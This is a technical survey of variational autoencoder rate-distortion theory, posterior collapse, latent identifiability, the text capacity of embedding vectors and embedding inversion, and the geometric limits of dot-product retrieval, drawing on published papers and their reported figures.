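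Yamaç and colleagues address this by also training on deliberately damaged copies. The network's output must be close to the clean picture and far from the damaged one, by a margin that depends on the amount of damage. The training damage included blur and noise but not rain or underwater pictures, so the results on the latter two are better evidence that the method generalises. The method is less effective when the anomaly is a different kind of object. On CIFAR-10, where the task is to tell one type of object from nine others, the average score was 71.3 percent, or 71.7 percent with a second stage of training.

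Replacing reconstruction error with a full code length would not work in every case either. Blurred pictures are more predictable than sharp ones, so even a good density model may give them shorter codes. Bouman and Heskes cite a 2019 study by Nalisnick and colleagues in which VAEs failed to detect some images unlike their training data.

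## Why equal code lengths can hide different representations

Suppose a source produces 00 or 11 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. We can build two models of this source, each with a latent variable z that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first, the decoder ignores z, gives each value of the first symbol a probability of ½, and predicts that the second symbol will match the first. In the second, the decoder outputs 00 if z is 0 and 11 if z is 1.

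Both models give 00 and 11 a probability of ½ each, so both have a code length of 1 bit, and no model can do better. But z carries no information about the data in the first model, which has a rate of 0 and a distortion of 1 bit. In the second model, z carries a full bit, so the rate is 1 bit and the distortion is 0.

In an intermediate model, the decoder outputs the pair that matches z with probability 0.9 and the other pair with probability 0.1. The two pairs are still equally likely overall, so if the encoder matches the true posterior, the total is still 1 bit, with 0.53 bits of rate and 0.47 bits of distortion. Changing 0.9 to other values between ½ and 1 gives every possible split of that bit between rate and distortion.

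### Bounds on the information in z

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that the same thing can happen with any data. They propose judging a representation by I(X; Z), the mutual information between the data and the latent variable. This is usually too hard to compute for a neural network, but it lies between two quantities that are easier to work with:

H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R

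Here H is the entropy of the data, D is the average distortion and R is the average rate.

To derive the upper bound, let q(z) be the distribution of z that the encoder produces over all the data. If the prior p(z) were equal to q(z), the rate would be exactly I(X; Z). Any other prior adds the usual penalty for coding with the wrong model:

R = I(X; Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

For the lower bound, the best possible decoder would give each x its true probability among the inputs that the encoder maps to z. The distortion would then be the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known, which is H − I(X; Z). A worse decoder adds a penalty Δ, its average divergence from the best one:

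D = H − I(X; Z) + Δ

The penalties are never negative, so the two bounds follow. Adding the equations gives

R + D = H + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + Δ

The mutual information between the data and z cancels in the sum R + D, so the ELBO, which is −(R + D), depends only on the entropy of the data and on how well the prior and decoder fit the encoder.

The rate can therefore be higher than the amount of information z carries. In the second model of 00 and 11, suppose the prior gives z = 0 a probability of 0.9, while the encoder still uses both values equally often. The average rate rises to 1.74 bits, but z still carries only 1 bit. Brekelmans and colleagues avoid this extra rate with their noise scheme, which in effect always uses the best prior. On black-and-white MNIST digits, the total with their scheme was 88.8 nats, compared with 89.8 for an ordinary VAE of the same size and 89.3 for a VAE with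 a learned prior.

### The rate-distortion plane

We can plot each model as a point on a graph, with rate on the horizontal axis and distortion on the vertical axis. The models with R + D = H lie on a straight line from a distortion of H at zero rate to zero distortion at a rate of H. No model can lie below this line. A poor prior moves a model to the right of it, and a poor decoder moves a model above it.

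Alemi and colleagues call the upper end of the line the auto-decoding limit, because z carries no information about the data and the decoder models the data by itself. The lower end is the auto-encoding limit, where z identifies each data point exactly. Every point on the line has the same ELBO. The models of 00 and 11 all lie on such a line, with H equal to 1 bit.

Real networks have limited power, so the best pairs of rate and distortion they can reach form a curve above the line. Training on the ELBO finds the point on the curve where one more bit of rate would reduce distortion by exactly one bit. Alemi and colleagues note that this point's position is sensitive to the relative power of the encoder, decoder and prior. Training therefore determines a particular rate, but that rate doesn't depend on whether z is useful for a later task.

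### Experiments at equal code length

Alemi and colleagues first used artificial data with a known latent variable. They tossed a biased coin, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, drew a number from one of two bell curves depending on the result, and recorded which of 30 bins the number fell into. They set the noise so that the bin carried 0.5 nats of information about the result, out of the 0.61 nats needed to identify it with certainty.

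A model trained on the ELBO matched the distribution of the bins almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. The same model, trained instead to minimise D + |σ − R| with a target rate σ of 0.5 nats, matched the data equally well with a rate of 0.4999 nats. Its latent values formed two clusters with about 70 and 30 percent of the probability, like the coin. Both methods gave essentially the same results from dozens of random starting points.

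The target of 0.5 nats came from knowing how the data were generated, and it sets only the amount of information the encoder stores. Many other encoders could store 0.5 nats about the bin, and with an ideal prior and decoder they would all have the same score. The network architecture or the training process must therefore have helped the encoder separate the two clusters.

The second experiment used black-and-white MNIST digits and 12 architectures, one for each combination of two encoders, two decoders and three priors. The simpler decoder treats the pixels as independent given z, and the more powerful one predicts each pixel from z and the earlier pixels. Alemi and colleagues trained the networks to minimise D + βR, where a larger β puts more weight on the rate and β = 1 gives the ordinary ELBO objective. They made 209 runs with different values of β and random starts.

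The table shows four runs of one architecture with the powerful decoder. The figures are in nats.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Total | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit and style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly exact copies |

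The first two totals differ by only 0.3 nats, but the networks behave differently. The network at β = 1.10 reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The new images it generated still looked good, because its decoder had learned what digits look like without using z. The network at β = 1.0 reconstructed a 2 as a similar 2 with an added loop at the bottom. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 2.3 nats, so 6.2 nats is enough for the digit and some of its style.

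On the other image set, Omniglot's handwritten characters, 14 models had totals below 91.2 nats, with rates ranging from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

These results confirm the theory only at low rates. On the ideal line, a network that copies digits almost exactly would have the same total as one that does not use z, but the best copier in the table had a total twice as large, in nats. Alemi and colleagues suspect that their priors were too weak to match the encoder's output at high rates. They also judged what z contained by looking at sample reconstructions, and did not test whether z helped with a task such as recognising digits.

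### Posterior collapse

The run at β = 1.10 is an example of posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every input. Since p(x) p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z), the true posterior equals the prior whenever the decoder gives x the same probability for every z. In some VAEs, only part of the latent variable collapses.

A powerful decoder is likely to ignore z. If it can model the data well by itself, putting one more bit into z saves at most one bit of distortion, so the total code gets no shorter. Using z may even lengthen the code, because the true posterior may then take a shape that the encoder cannot match. If the decoder ignores z, the encoder only has to output the prior, which it can do exactly.

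Collapse can also occur with a simple decoder. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied VAEs whose decoder adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ² to its output. They conclude that collapse occurs when σ² exceeds the data's variance in its most variable direction. In a test with artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the rate fell to zero as σ² reached 1.

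We can see why from the points on the page, whose horizontal and vertical variances are 4 and 1. With a linear decoder and two latent numbers, the best VAE divides its bits by the reverse water-filling rule, with σ² as the water level. If σ² is 1, the VAE uses 1 bit for the horizontal position and none for the vertical one. If σ² is 4 or more, it uses no bits for either. Training that ends there has found the best solution for that σ², which is why Li and colleagues say that collapse is not merely an optimisation failure.

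For nonlinear decoders, the threshold is less decisive. It marks where small changes to a collapsed network stop helping, but a large change may still help. Suppose one value in a thousand is 30 and the rest are 0, so the variance is about 0.9. With σ² = 1, the threshold predicts collapse. Yet a collapsed model would need about 450 more nats to encode each 30 than a model that used z to flag it, and the flag would take only about 10 nats.

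### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is to set β below 1. This assumes that the networks' best points form a curve. On the ideal line, where D = H − R, the weighted objective is

D + βR = H − (1 − β)R

The weighted total is lowest at the highest possible rate if β is below 1, and at zero rate if β is above 1. At β = 1 every point is equally good, so no value of β selects a point in the middle. Unless β is 1, the weighted total is also no longer the code length.

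That matters little to someone who only wants z. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), a study of language models that reason in vectors instead of words, trains a VAE at β = 0.01. Both the encoder and decoder are based on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, and the encoder produces 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers each. These vectors are the training targets for another model, which never uses the VAE's decoder.

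A related method starts with a weight of zero on the rate and raises it to 1 during training. Because the final objective is the ordinary ELBO, the method assumes that the network collapses early, before the encoder has learned anything useful, and that it will keep using z once it has started. Alemi and colleagues raised the weight gradually for the runs in the table. When they compared all 12 architectures at β = 1, those with the powerful decoder generally ignored z. According to one caption, only one architecture kept the identity of the digit while varying its details, and according to another, none did.

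Setting a target rate can select a point in the middle of the line, but someone has to know a suitable rate. The rate is also only an upper bound on the information in z. For example, an encoder that outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input has a rate of 0.5 nats under a standard Gaussian prior, although z carries no information about the input. Training tends to discourage this, because an encoder that puts information into z can have less distortion at the same rate. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Rezende and Viola instead set a target for the distortion, which they consider easier to choose, and let the training program adjust β to meet it.

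Weakening the decoder makes z necessary. If the decoder in the example of 00 and 11 must predict the two symbols separately, a model that ignores z needs 2 bits, while one that stores the outcome in z still needs only 1. This approach assumes that the designer knows which patterns the decoder should be unable to model by itself. The restriction may also lengthen the code. On MNIST, the simpler decoders did worse than the powerful ones at the lowest rates, but the two kinds were about equal at rates above 22 nats.

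Li and colleagues' threshold suggests fitting σ² to the data as another remedy for Gaussian decoders. In a collapsed network, the best single σ² is the average variance, which is 2.5 for the points on the page. This is below the largest variance, 4, so the network can improve by using z. But Li and colleagues treat the components of the data as independent given z, so their analysis does not cover decoders that predict each pixel from earlier ones.

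Later work has not settled on one solution. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs exactly when the data cannot distinguish between values of z and proposes decoders that rule this out without changing the ELBO. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025), Song, Kim and Lee object that such methods restrict the choice of architecture and that reweighting the rate gives an unsatisfactory trade-off. They add a training loss term that rewards recovering z from the decoder's output. *λ-VAE* (2026) still describes collapse as a well-documented failure mode and proposes equalising variances to prevent it.

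### Rotating the latent variables

Two models can also have the same rate and distortion but arrange the information in z differently. Suppose a model of simple drawings uses two numbers for z, with a standard Gaussian prior. The first number controls the size of a shape and the second controls its brightness. We can rotate every z by 45 degrees and have the decoder rotate it back before drawing. Rotation doesn't change the prior, so the model generates the same pictures with the same probabilities, but each number in z now affects both size and brightness.

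If the encoder can make the same rotation, z carries as much information as before, so setting a target rate does not distinguish the two representations. Turning each z by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, as in a whirlpool, also leaves a Gaussian prior unchanged. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, describe a general version of the problem, in which many models have the same prior and the same p(x) but entirely different latent variables.

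If training can also change the prior, even more models can have the same likelihood. A prior with variance 4 and a decoder that outputs z give the same data distribution as a prior with variance 1 and a decoder that outputs 2z. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds on Negative Log Likelihood* (Lastras-Montaño, 2019) shows that any improvement in likelihood from changing the prior can also come from changing the decoder, as long as some function turns samples from the old prior into samples from the new one. We therefore cannot tell from the likelihood whether a pattern in the data belongs in the distribution of z or in the decoder.

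A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes its latent variables, up to a stated set of transformations such as rotations. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, studied identifiability for data with p yes-or-no variables, such as whether a student answers each of p test questions correctly. In this example, z describes the student's abilities. The probability of a correct answer to question j is f(βⱼ + αⱼ · z), where f is a fixed rising curve, βⱼ sets how easy the question is, and αⱼ sets how much each ability matters. (This βⱼ is unrelated to the weight on the rate.) The distribution of abilities can have almost any shape.

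Cui and Xu prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every choice of parameters, even when the mean and scale of the abilities z are fixed and rotated versions are treated as the same. A suitable change in the distribution of abilities can cancel any small enough change to the parameters, leaving the probability of every possible set of answers exactly the same. Fixing any finite number of further moments of the abilities does not remove the problem.

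They also prove that the remaining ambiguity is small if there are many questions. The largest difference between two sets of parameters that give the same data is at most

C exp(−c (log p)²)

for large enough p, where C and c are positive constants. If both constants were 1, the bound would be 0.005 for 10 questions and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100. Roughly, a student's answers to many questions almost determine the student's abilities, so there is little room to change the distribution of abilities to make up for different parameters. In a simulation with one ability and six questions, the range of equivalent changes in the scale of the αⱼ was already only about 10⁻³⁴. It was larger with three abilities.

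The theorem assumes that the parameters are bounded, that extreme abilities are rare, and that the questions together depend enough on every ability. It also takes the number of abilities as given, because Cui and Xu show that a model with an extra ability of little effect can produce the same data as a model without it. The bound on the ambiguity in the distribution of abilities is weaker and shrinks in proportion to 1/√p.

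Cui and Xu point out that their model includes a VAE for binary data with a learned prior, but its decoder has only one layer, and they leave more complex decoders to future work. The result also does not determine the rotation of z, so even with a million questions, the answers alone would not show whether a coordinate of z stands for algebra or for a mixture of algebra and geometry.

### Whether architecture and training settle the choice

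One could accept all this and still object that no model is trained with unlimited freedom. A network's architecture and training method may favour one of the equivalent solutions.

Kumar and Poole give an example in which rotating z changes the code length. The encoder in most VAEs outputs a separate mean and variance for each number in z, so it cannot represent correlations between them. Suppose the true posterior has variances of 0.1 and 0.4 and no correlation, which the encoder can match exactly. Rotating z by 45 degrees makes the two numbers correlated. The encoder's best approximation then has a variance of 0.16 for each number, which adds 0.32 bits to the code length. The rotation leaves p(x) unchanged but lowers the ELBO, so training favors the unrotated z. If the two variances had been equal, the rotation would not have changed the code length.

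Kumar and Poole tested this by training small VAEs many times on 4,000 artificial points with two latent variables. With this kind of encoder, runs with a higher ELBO converged on the same latent directions, apart from their order and sign. But these directions need not match the real causes of the data. With a linear decoder and unequal variances, the encoder favours the principal components, which are at right angles, while the real causes might not be. Kumar and Poole also acknowledge that in earlier experiments by Locatello and colleagues, how well VAEs separated the causes of variation depended on the random seed. They suggest that training may have stopped short of the best solution, the measures of separation may have been too sensitive, or there may have been too little data.

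Extra information can narrow the choice of representation more reliably. *Identifying Through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (Li, Hooi and Lee, 2019) uses a theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues that requires a second observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. If the latent variables are independent given this variable, and their distributions change enough with it, the data determine certain functions of the latent variables up to a linear map. Without such information, independent latent variables cannot in general be recovered through an unknown nonlinear function.

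These results concern models that reach the best possible score, but real training only comes close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether coming close is enough. They studied networks that turn an input into an embedding and compare it with a vector for each possible output, as many image classifiers and language models do. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, their embeddings are the same up to a linear map. But if the probabilities differ at all, there may be no linear map between the embeddings, even if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities is arbitrarily small.

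Suppose two networks are both nearly certain that a picture shows a cat, but one places its embedding near those of dogs and the other places it near those of ships. The probabilities of "dog" and "ship" are both close to zero, so this difference hardly affects the code length. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks like this and made the output vectors longer, which makes the predictions more certain. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the two networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of their embeddings, on a scale where 1 means that a linear map relates them exactly, never rose above 0.001.

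They also repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Two of the resulting networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity of only 0.55. In one, the truck pictures lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other, between the cars and the horses. The two networks therefore had nearly equal code lengths but different embeddings. This is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal predictions, because the divergence between the two was about 1.1, so they often gave different probabilities for the same picture. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which leaves few ways to place ten classes next to each other.

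Nielsen and colleagues' tests of network size give the reply some support. On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, the predictions and embeddings of wider networks varied less between random starts. They also define a stricter measure of the difference between two networks' predictions, which gives weight to differences between very small probabilities. If two networks are close enough by this measure, their embeddings must be similar. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for that guarantee to apply.

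## How much information an embedding vector can hold

The capacity of an embedding can mean how many texts its digits could distinguish, how much of a text a decoder can recover from it, or which relationships between texts its distances can express. A vector may do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

### The storage bound

Suppose a vector has d numbers and a computer stores each one in b bits. There are then at most 2^(db) different vectors. If a decoder always turns the same vector into the same text, it can produce at most 2^(db) different texts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L sequences of L tokens, so one vector can represent any such sequence only if V^L is no larger than 2^(db). Taking logarithms gives

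L ≤ d × b / log₂ V

The language model Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and represents each input token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes 65,536 bits. Identifying an arbitrary token from the vocabulary takes 16.97 bits, so one vector can hold at most about 3,860 tokens.

This limit applies to arbitrary sequences, but ordinary text is more predictable. If a good model can compress it to 3 bits per token, 65,536 bits are enough for almost 22,000 tokens. In normal use, each of these vectors represents a single token.

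### A vector optimised for one text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this space a language model can use. They placed one vector in front of a text, froze the model's parameters, and adjusted the vector in up to 5,000 small steps to lower the model's cross-entropy on the text. The method has no encoder, so each text needs its own optimisation, which took up to 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. To read a text back, the model generates from the vector.

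The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and sequences of random words drawn from a list of 100,000. A length counted as reproducible if the model predicted more than 99 percent of the tokens correctly. The table shows the longest reproducible length and the number of bits gained, which is the cross-entropy of the text without the vector minus the cross-entropy with it.

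| Model | Numbers in vector | Book tokens | Bits gained, books | Random-word tokens | Bits gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold twice as many tokens of a book as of random words, but the bits gained were nearly the same. The model can predict much of a book from the preceding words, so the vector has to supply fewer bits per token, roughly 3 for books compared with 6 for random words. The token count therefore depends on both what the vector stores and what the model predicts by itself, while the bits gained measure only the vector's contribution.

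Results on texts too long to reproduce support this reading. For a given model, the vector lowered the cross-entropy of these texts by about the same number of bits whatever their length. The model reproduced a text perfectly when the text's original cross-entropy was below that number. Llama-3.1-8B also reproduced 1,568 tokens of the recent fan fiction, where the vector lowered cross-entropy by 4,769 bits, so memorised books do not explain the results.

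The separation is less clear for the Pythia models, which gained 26 to 46 percent more bits on random words than on books. Part of that gain may come from the vector encoding the fact that the text is not made of sentences, which would improve every prediction without storing any particular word.

Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same size, but the Llama model gained more than twice as many bits. Capacity in these experiments therefore depends on both the vector and the decoder. Even Llama-3.1-8B gained only about 7 percent of the 65,536 bits that its vector takes up.

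### Fewer vectors but more bits

Kuratov and colleagues describe their result as a compression ratio of up to 1,500, the number of token vectors that one vector replaces. This could save a lot of computation in a transformer, the usual type of language model, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of vectors.

The vector needs more storage than the text it encodes. Its 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, take up 8,192 bytes. Kuratov and colleagues calculate in an appendix that the original text is only about 0.8 times as large, or roughly 6,500 bytes. Arithmetic coding with the much smaller Pythia-160M shrinks passages from the same books by a factor of 6.8, which would bring this text below 1,000 bytes.

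The same holds for longer texts. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. They estimate that *The Hobbit*, at about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. Those vectors would take up about a megabyte, twice the size of the plain text.

Some of the bits are wasted because many different vectors reproduce the same text, and these bits only specify which of those vectors the optimisation found. Storing each number less precisely might also save space, but the experiments do not show how much the numbers can be rounded before the vector stops reproducing the text.

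### From 99 percent to exact reproduction

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens even after it has made a mistake. In real generation, as in arithmetic decoding, one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568 tokens. Accuracy was 99.96 percent with teacher forcing but averaged 40 percent in free generation. The standard deviation in free generation was 49 percentage points, close to the highest possible with that average, so most texts must have come out either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The few errors under teacher forcing tended to fall on the first two tokens, where a mistake can affect nearly the whole text.

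Tarasov and colleagues therefore build up the text one token at a time. They optimise the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then add the second and continue from the same vector. They stop when the optimisation can no longer reach perfect accuracy within a fixed number of steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors in free generation, a gain of 4,391 bits. Parameterising the vector differently raised the average to 1,697 tokens. Since changing the optimisation method can raise the figure, these results are lower bounds on how much a vector can hold.

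How much a vector can hold also depends on the decoder's depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained them. One layer could reproduce 97 tokens, two layers 184 and four layers 400, compared with 1,438 for all 32. They conclude that capacity always rises with depth, but in their table the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. The brief retraining, which the full model did not receive, may explain this exception.

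Decoding one token after another also helps, since each token makes the next easier to predict. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help by having a frozen model output all the tokens in a single pass. With one optimised vector, the model could produce only a single token, but with two it could produce hundreds. The model's own text was no easier to reproduce than natural text, which makes sense if the model cannot use earlier tokens to predict later ones.

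A vector that reproduces a text perfectly may be useless for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues, and put a vector optimised to reproduce the passage in front of the passage itself. The vector should have been redundant, but it reduced accuracy from 62 to 41 percent, where guessing would give 25. In a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. When they prevented the model's first several layers from reading the vector, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to work by forcing the model to produce a particular output, rather than by giving it information it can use in other ways.

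### What a trained encoder produces in one pass

These experiments show that suitable vectors exist, but finding one takes thousands of steps for each text. A practical encoder has to compute vectors directly for texts it has never seen, and current encoders fit far less text into each vector.

*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) trains an encoder that turns a stretch of text into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and a decoder that reproduces the text from it. Li compared this system with SONAR, an earlier sentence autoencoder with vectors of the same size, on 500 Wikipedia passages. The overlap scores measure how many short word sequences the copy shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

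| Length in tokens | Exact copies, Li | Exact copies, SONAR | Overlap, Li | Overlap, SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.0% | 14.6% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 45.2% | 6.6% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The storage bound is over 1,000 tokens at 16 bits per number and with this encoder's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues used optimisation to fit 96 tokens of a book into a vector of the same size with Pythia-410M, the model Li used as the encoder. This comparison favours optimisation because Li's decoder is smaller, with 130 million parameters. With a decoder similar to Li's and a slightly smaller vector, Kuratov and colleagues fitted only 32 tokens.

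Trained autoencoders can reproduce long texts if they use many vectors. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) describes a small language model split into an encoder and a decoder with 256 vectors between them. The best version reproduced 97.4 percent of news articles of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, while an older autoencoder with 15 times as many parameters reproduced 13.4 percent. For a 1,024-token article, each vector represents only four tokens. Each vector has 896 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the 256 vectors take up about 459,000 bytes, roughly 100 times the size of a 4,600-character article. Pathak and colleagues wanted a fixed-size representation for image-style generative models, so the number of bits did not matter to them.

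*Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reports compressing 1,200 to 1,300 tokens into 64 vectors, or about 20 tokens per vector. Its 98.4 percent precision is an average, so many documents may still be copied imperfectly. The autoencoder in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compresses only four tokens into each vector, but it uses just ten numbers per vector and reconstructs over 99.9 percent of tokens correctly. The number of tokens per vector is therefore a poor guide to how efficiently an encoder uses its numbers.

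*CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion, describes a failed attempt to close the gap by optimising vectors for many texts and training an encoder to predict them. The encoder could memorise a small set of optimised vectors but learned no mapping that worked for new text.

The vectors are poor training targets because many vectors that are far apart can encode the same text. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same text from different random starts and found that they were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Every straight line they checked between two such vectors passed through points that decoded with errors. A network trained on squared error tends to predict the average of the correct vectors, which may itself be wrong.

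Tarasov and colleagues found a similar failure to generalise. When they restricted the vectors for 50 texts to a shared 256-dimensional subspace, SmolLM2 could still reproduce 742 tokens per text on average. When they used that subspace for 50 new texts, the average fell to 9 tokens. They list as an open problem how to build a fast encoder that produces such vectors in one pass and makes them useful for other tasks.

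### Recovering text from ordinary embeddings

Search engines use embeddings from encoders trained to compare texts, not to preserve their wording. Organisations sometimes store these embeddings in place of the text, assuming that nobody can recover the text from them. Researchers test this assumption with inversion models, which are trained to reconstruct text from its embedding.

The best-known method comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker needs to be able to run the encoder on any text, but does not need to see inside it. The method, called vec2text, has these steps:

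1. Embed millions of known texts and train a network to guess a text from its embedding.
2. Use this network to make a first guess at the unknown text.
3. Embed the guess and compare the result with the target embedding.
4. Give a second network the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and have it write a better guess.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the embeddings stop getting closer.

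In 2023, the strongest version of this attack recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. A reproducibility study, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), also describes how adding noise can weaken such attacks.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to two commercial encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral, and to GTR-base, an older open one. The tests used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed five rounds of correction. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

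| Type of text | GTR-base, 768 numbers | mistral-embed, 1,024 numbers | text-embedding-3-small, 1,536 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Elaasar and Lopes used a weaker attack than Morris and colleagues. It recovered at most 15 percent of the texts from GTR-base, which both groups attacked, so the lower rates don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. The ranking of the encoders may also depend on the attack, and Elaasar and Lopes trained each inversion model only once.

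Other recent attacks need less preparation. The correction model in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) can be trained once, on a different encoder from the one under attack. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training on pairs of texts and embeddings. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the encoder to find which ones have embeddings near the target. Recovery rates can be much higher when the attacker has a language model's internal activations, which provide much more information than a single embedding. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports 97.5 percent exact recovery on web text from such activations.

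An exact recovery proves that the embedding, together with the attacker's knowledge of language, was enough to identify the text. Elaasar and Lopes caution that they ran no test without the embedding, so they cannot separate its contribution from what the inversion model would guess anyway. This matters most for partial matches, since a fluent guess on the right topic will share some words with the original. It matters less for exact matches because, without an embedding, the model would have no information to distinguish one target from another, so it could match 47 percent of the texts only if nearly half of them were identical.

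The number of bits that the embedding supplied is harder to determine. A question that begins "What are the symptoms of" needs only a few more bits to complete, which may be why health questions were the easiest to recover. In a tally of exact matches, recovering such a question counts the same as recovering a line of unusual code. Kuratov and colleagues measure how much the text's cross-entropy falls once the vector is known, which would distinguish the two cases.

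A failed inversion proves much less, because a better attack might succeed. An 80-character text takes at most 640 bits at one byte per character, while an embedding of 1,536 16-bit numbers can hold 24,576 bits. Limited storage therefore cannot explain why the attack did not recover most of the Wikipedia passages exactly. Either the encoder discarded the exact wording or the attack failed to recover it.

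### What distances and dot products can express

A search engine usually compares embeddings rather than decoding them. It often uses a dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is highest when they point the same way. An embedding can contain a fact that a decoder could extract but that has no useful effect on the dot product.

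Comparing Li's encoder with SONAR gives some evidence that vectors that preserve text more accurately don't necessarily have more useful distances between them. Li's encoder produced exact copies of short passages far more often than SONAR. But SONAR, which was trained partly to place similar sentences close together, did better on all four tests of whether distances between vectors reflect similarity of meaning or help find relevant documents.

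Even with ideal training, ranking by dot product can return only some sets of documents. Suppose 100 documents have embeddings spaced evenly around a circle, and a query is another point on the circle. The two documents with the highest scores are always neighbours. There are 4,950 pairs of documents but only 100 pairs of neighbours, so no query can return the other 4,850 pairs as its top two results.

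In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) derive a general limit. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that each relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. This margin protects the ranking from rounding and other noise.

Consider two queries that should return different sets of k documents. Some document i belongs only to the first set, and some document j only to the second. The first query must favour i over j by 2γ, and the second must favour j over i by 2γ. Since the vectors for i and j are at most 2 apart, this is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart. We can therefore put a ball of radius γ around each query without any overlap, and all the balls fit inside a larger one of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so there is room for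 at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries. If every set of k documents out of n needs its own query, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return every pair, 425 to return every set of 100, and 3,296 to return every set of 1,000.

The limit depends on the margin. Weller and colleagues note that with no required margin and unlimited precision, 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, or 2k + 1 if the vectors must have length 1. Documents spaced evenly around a circle show why precision matters. Two dimensions are enough to rank any one of them first, because the query can point straight at it. However, its score is only 0.002 higher than the next one with 100 documents, and 0.00002 higher with 1,000, which is less than the spacing between 16-bit numbers close to 1. As with reconstruction,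 the number of dimensions sets a firm limit only when precision is also limited.

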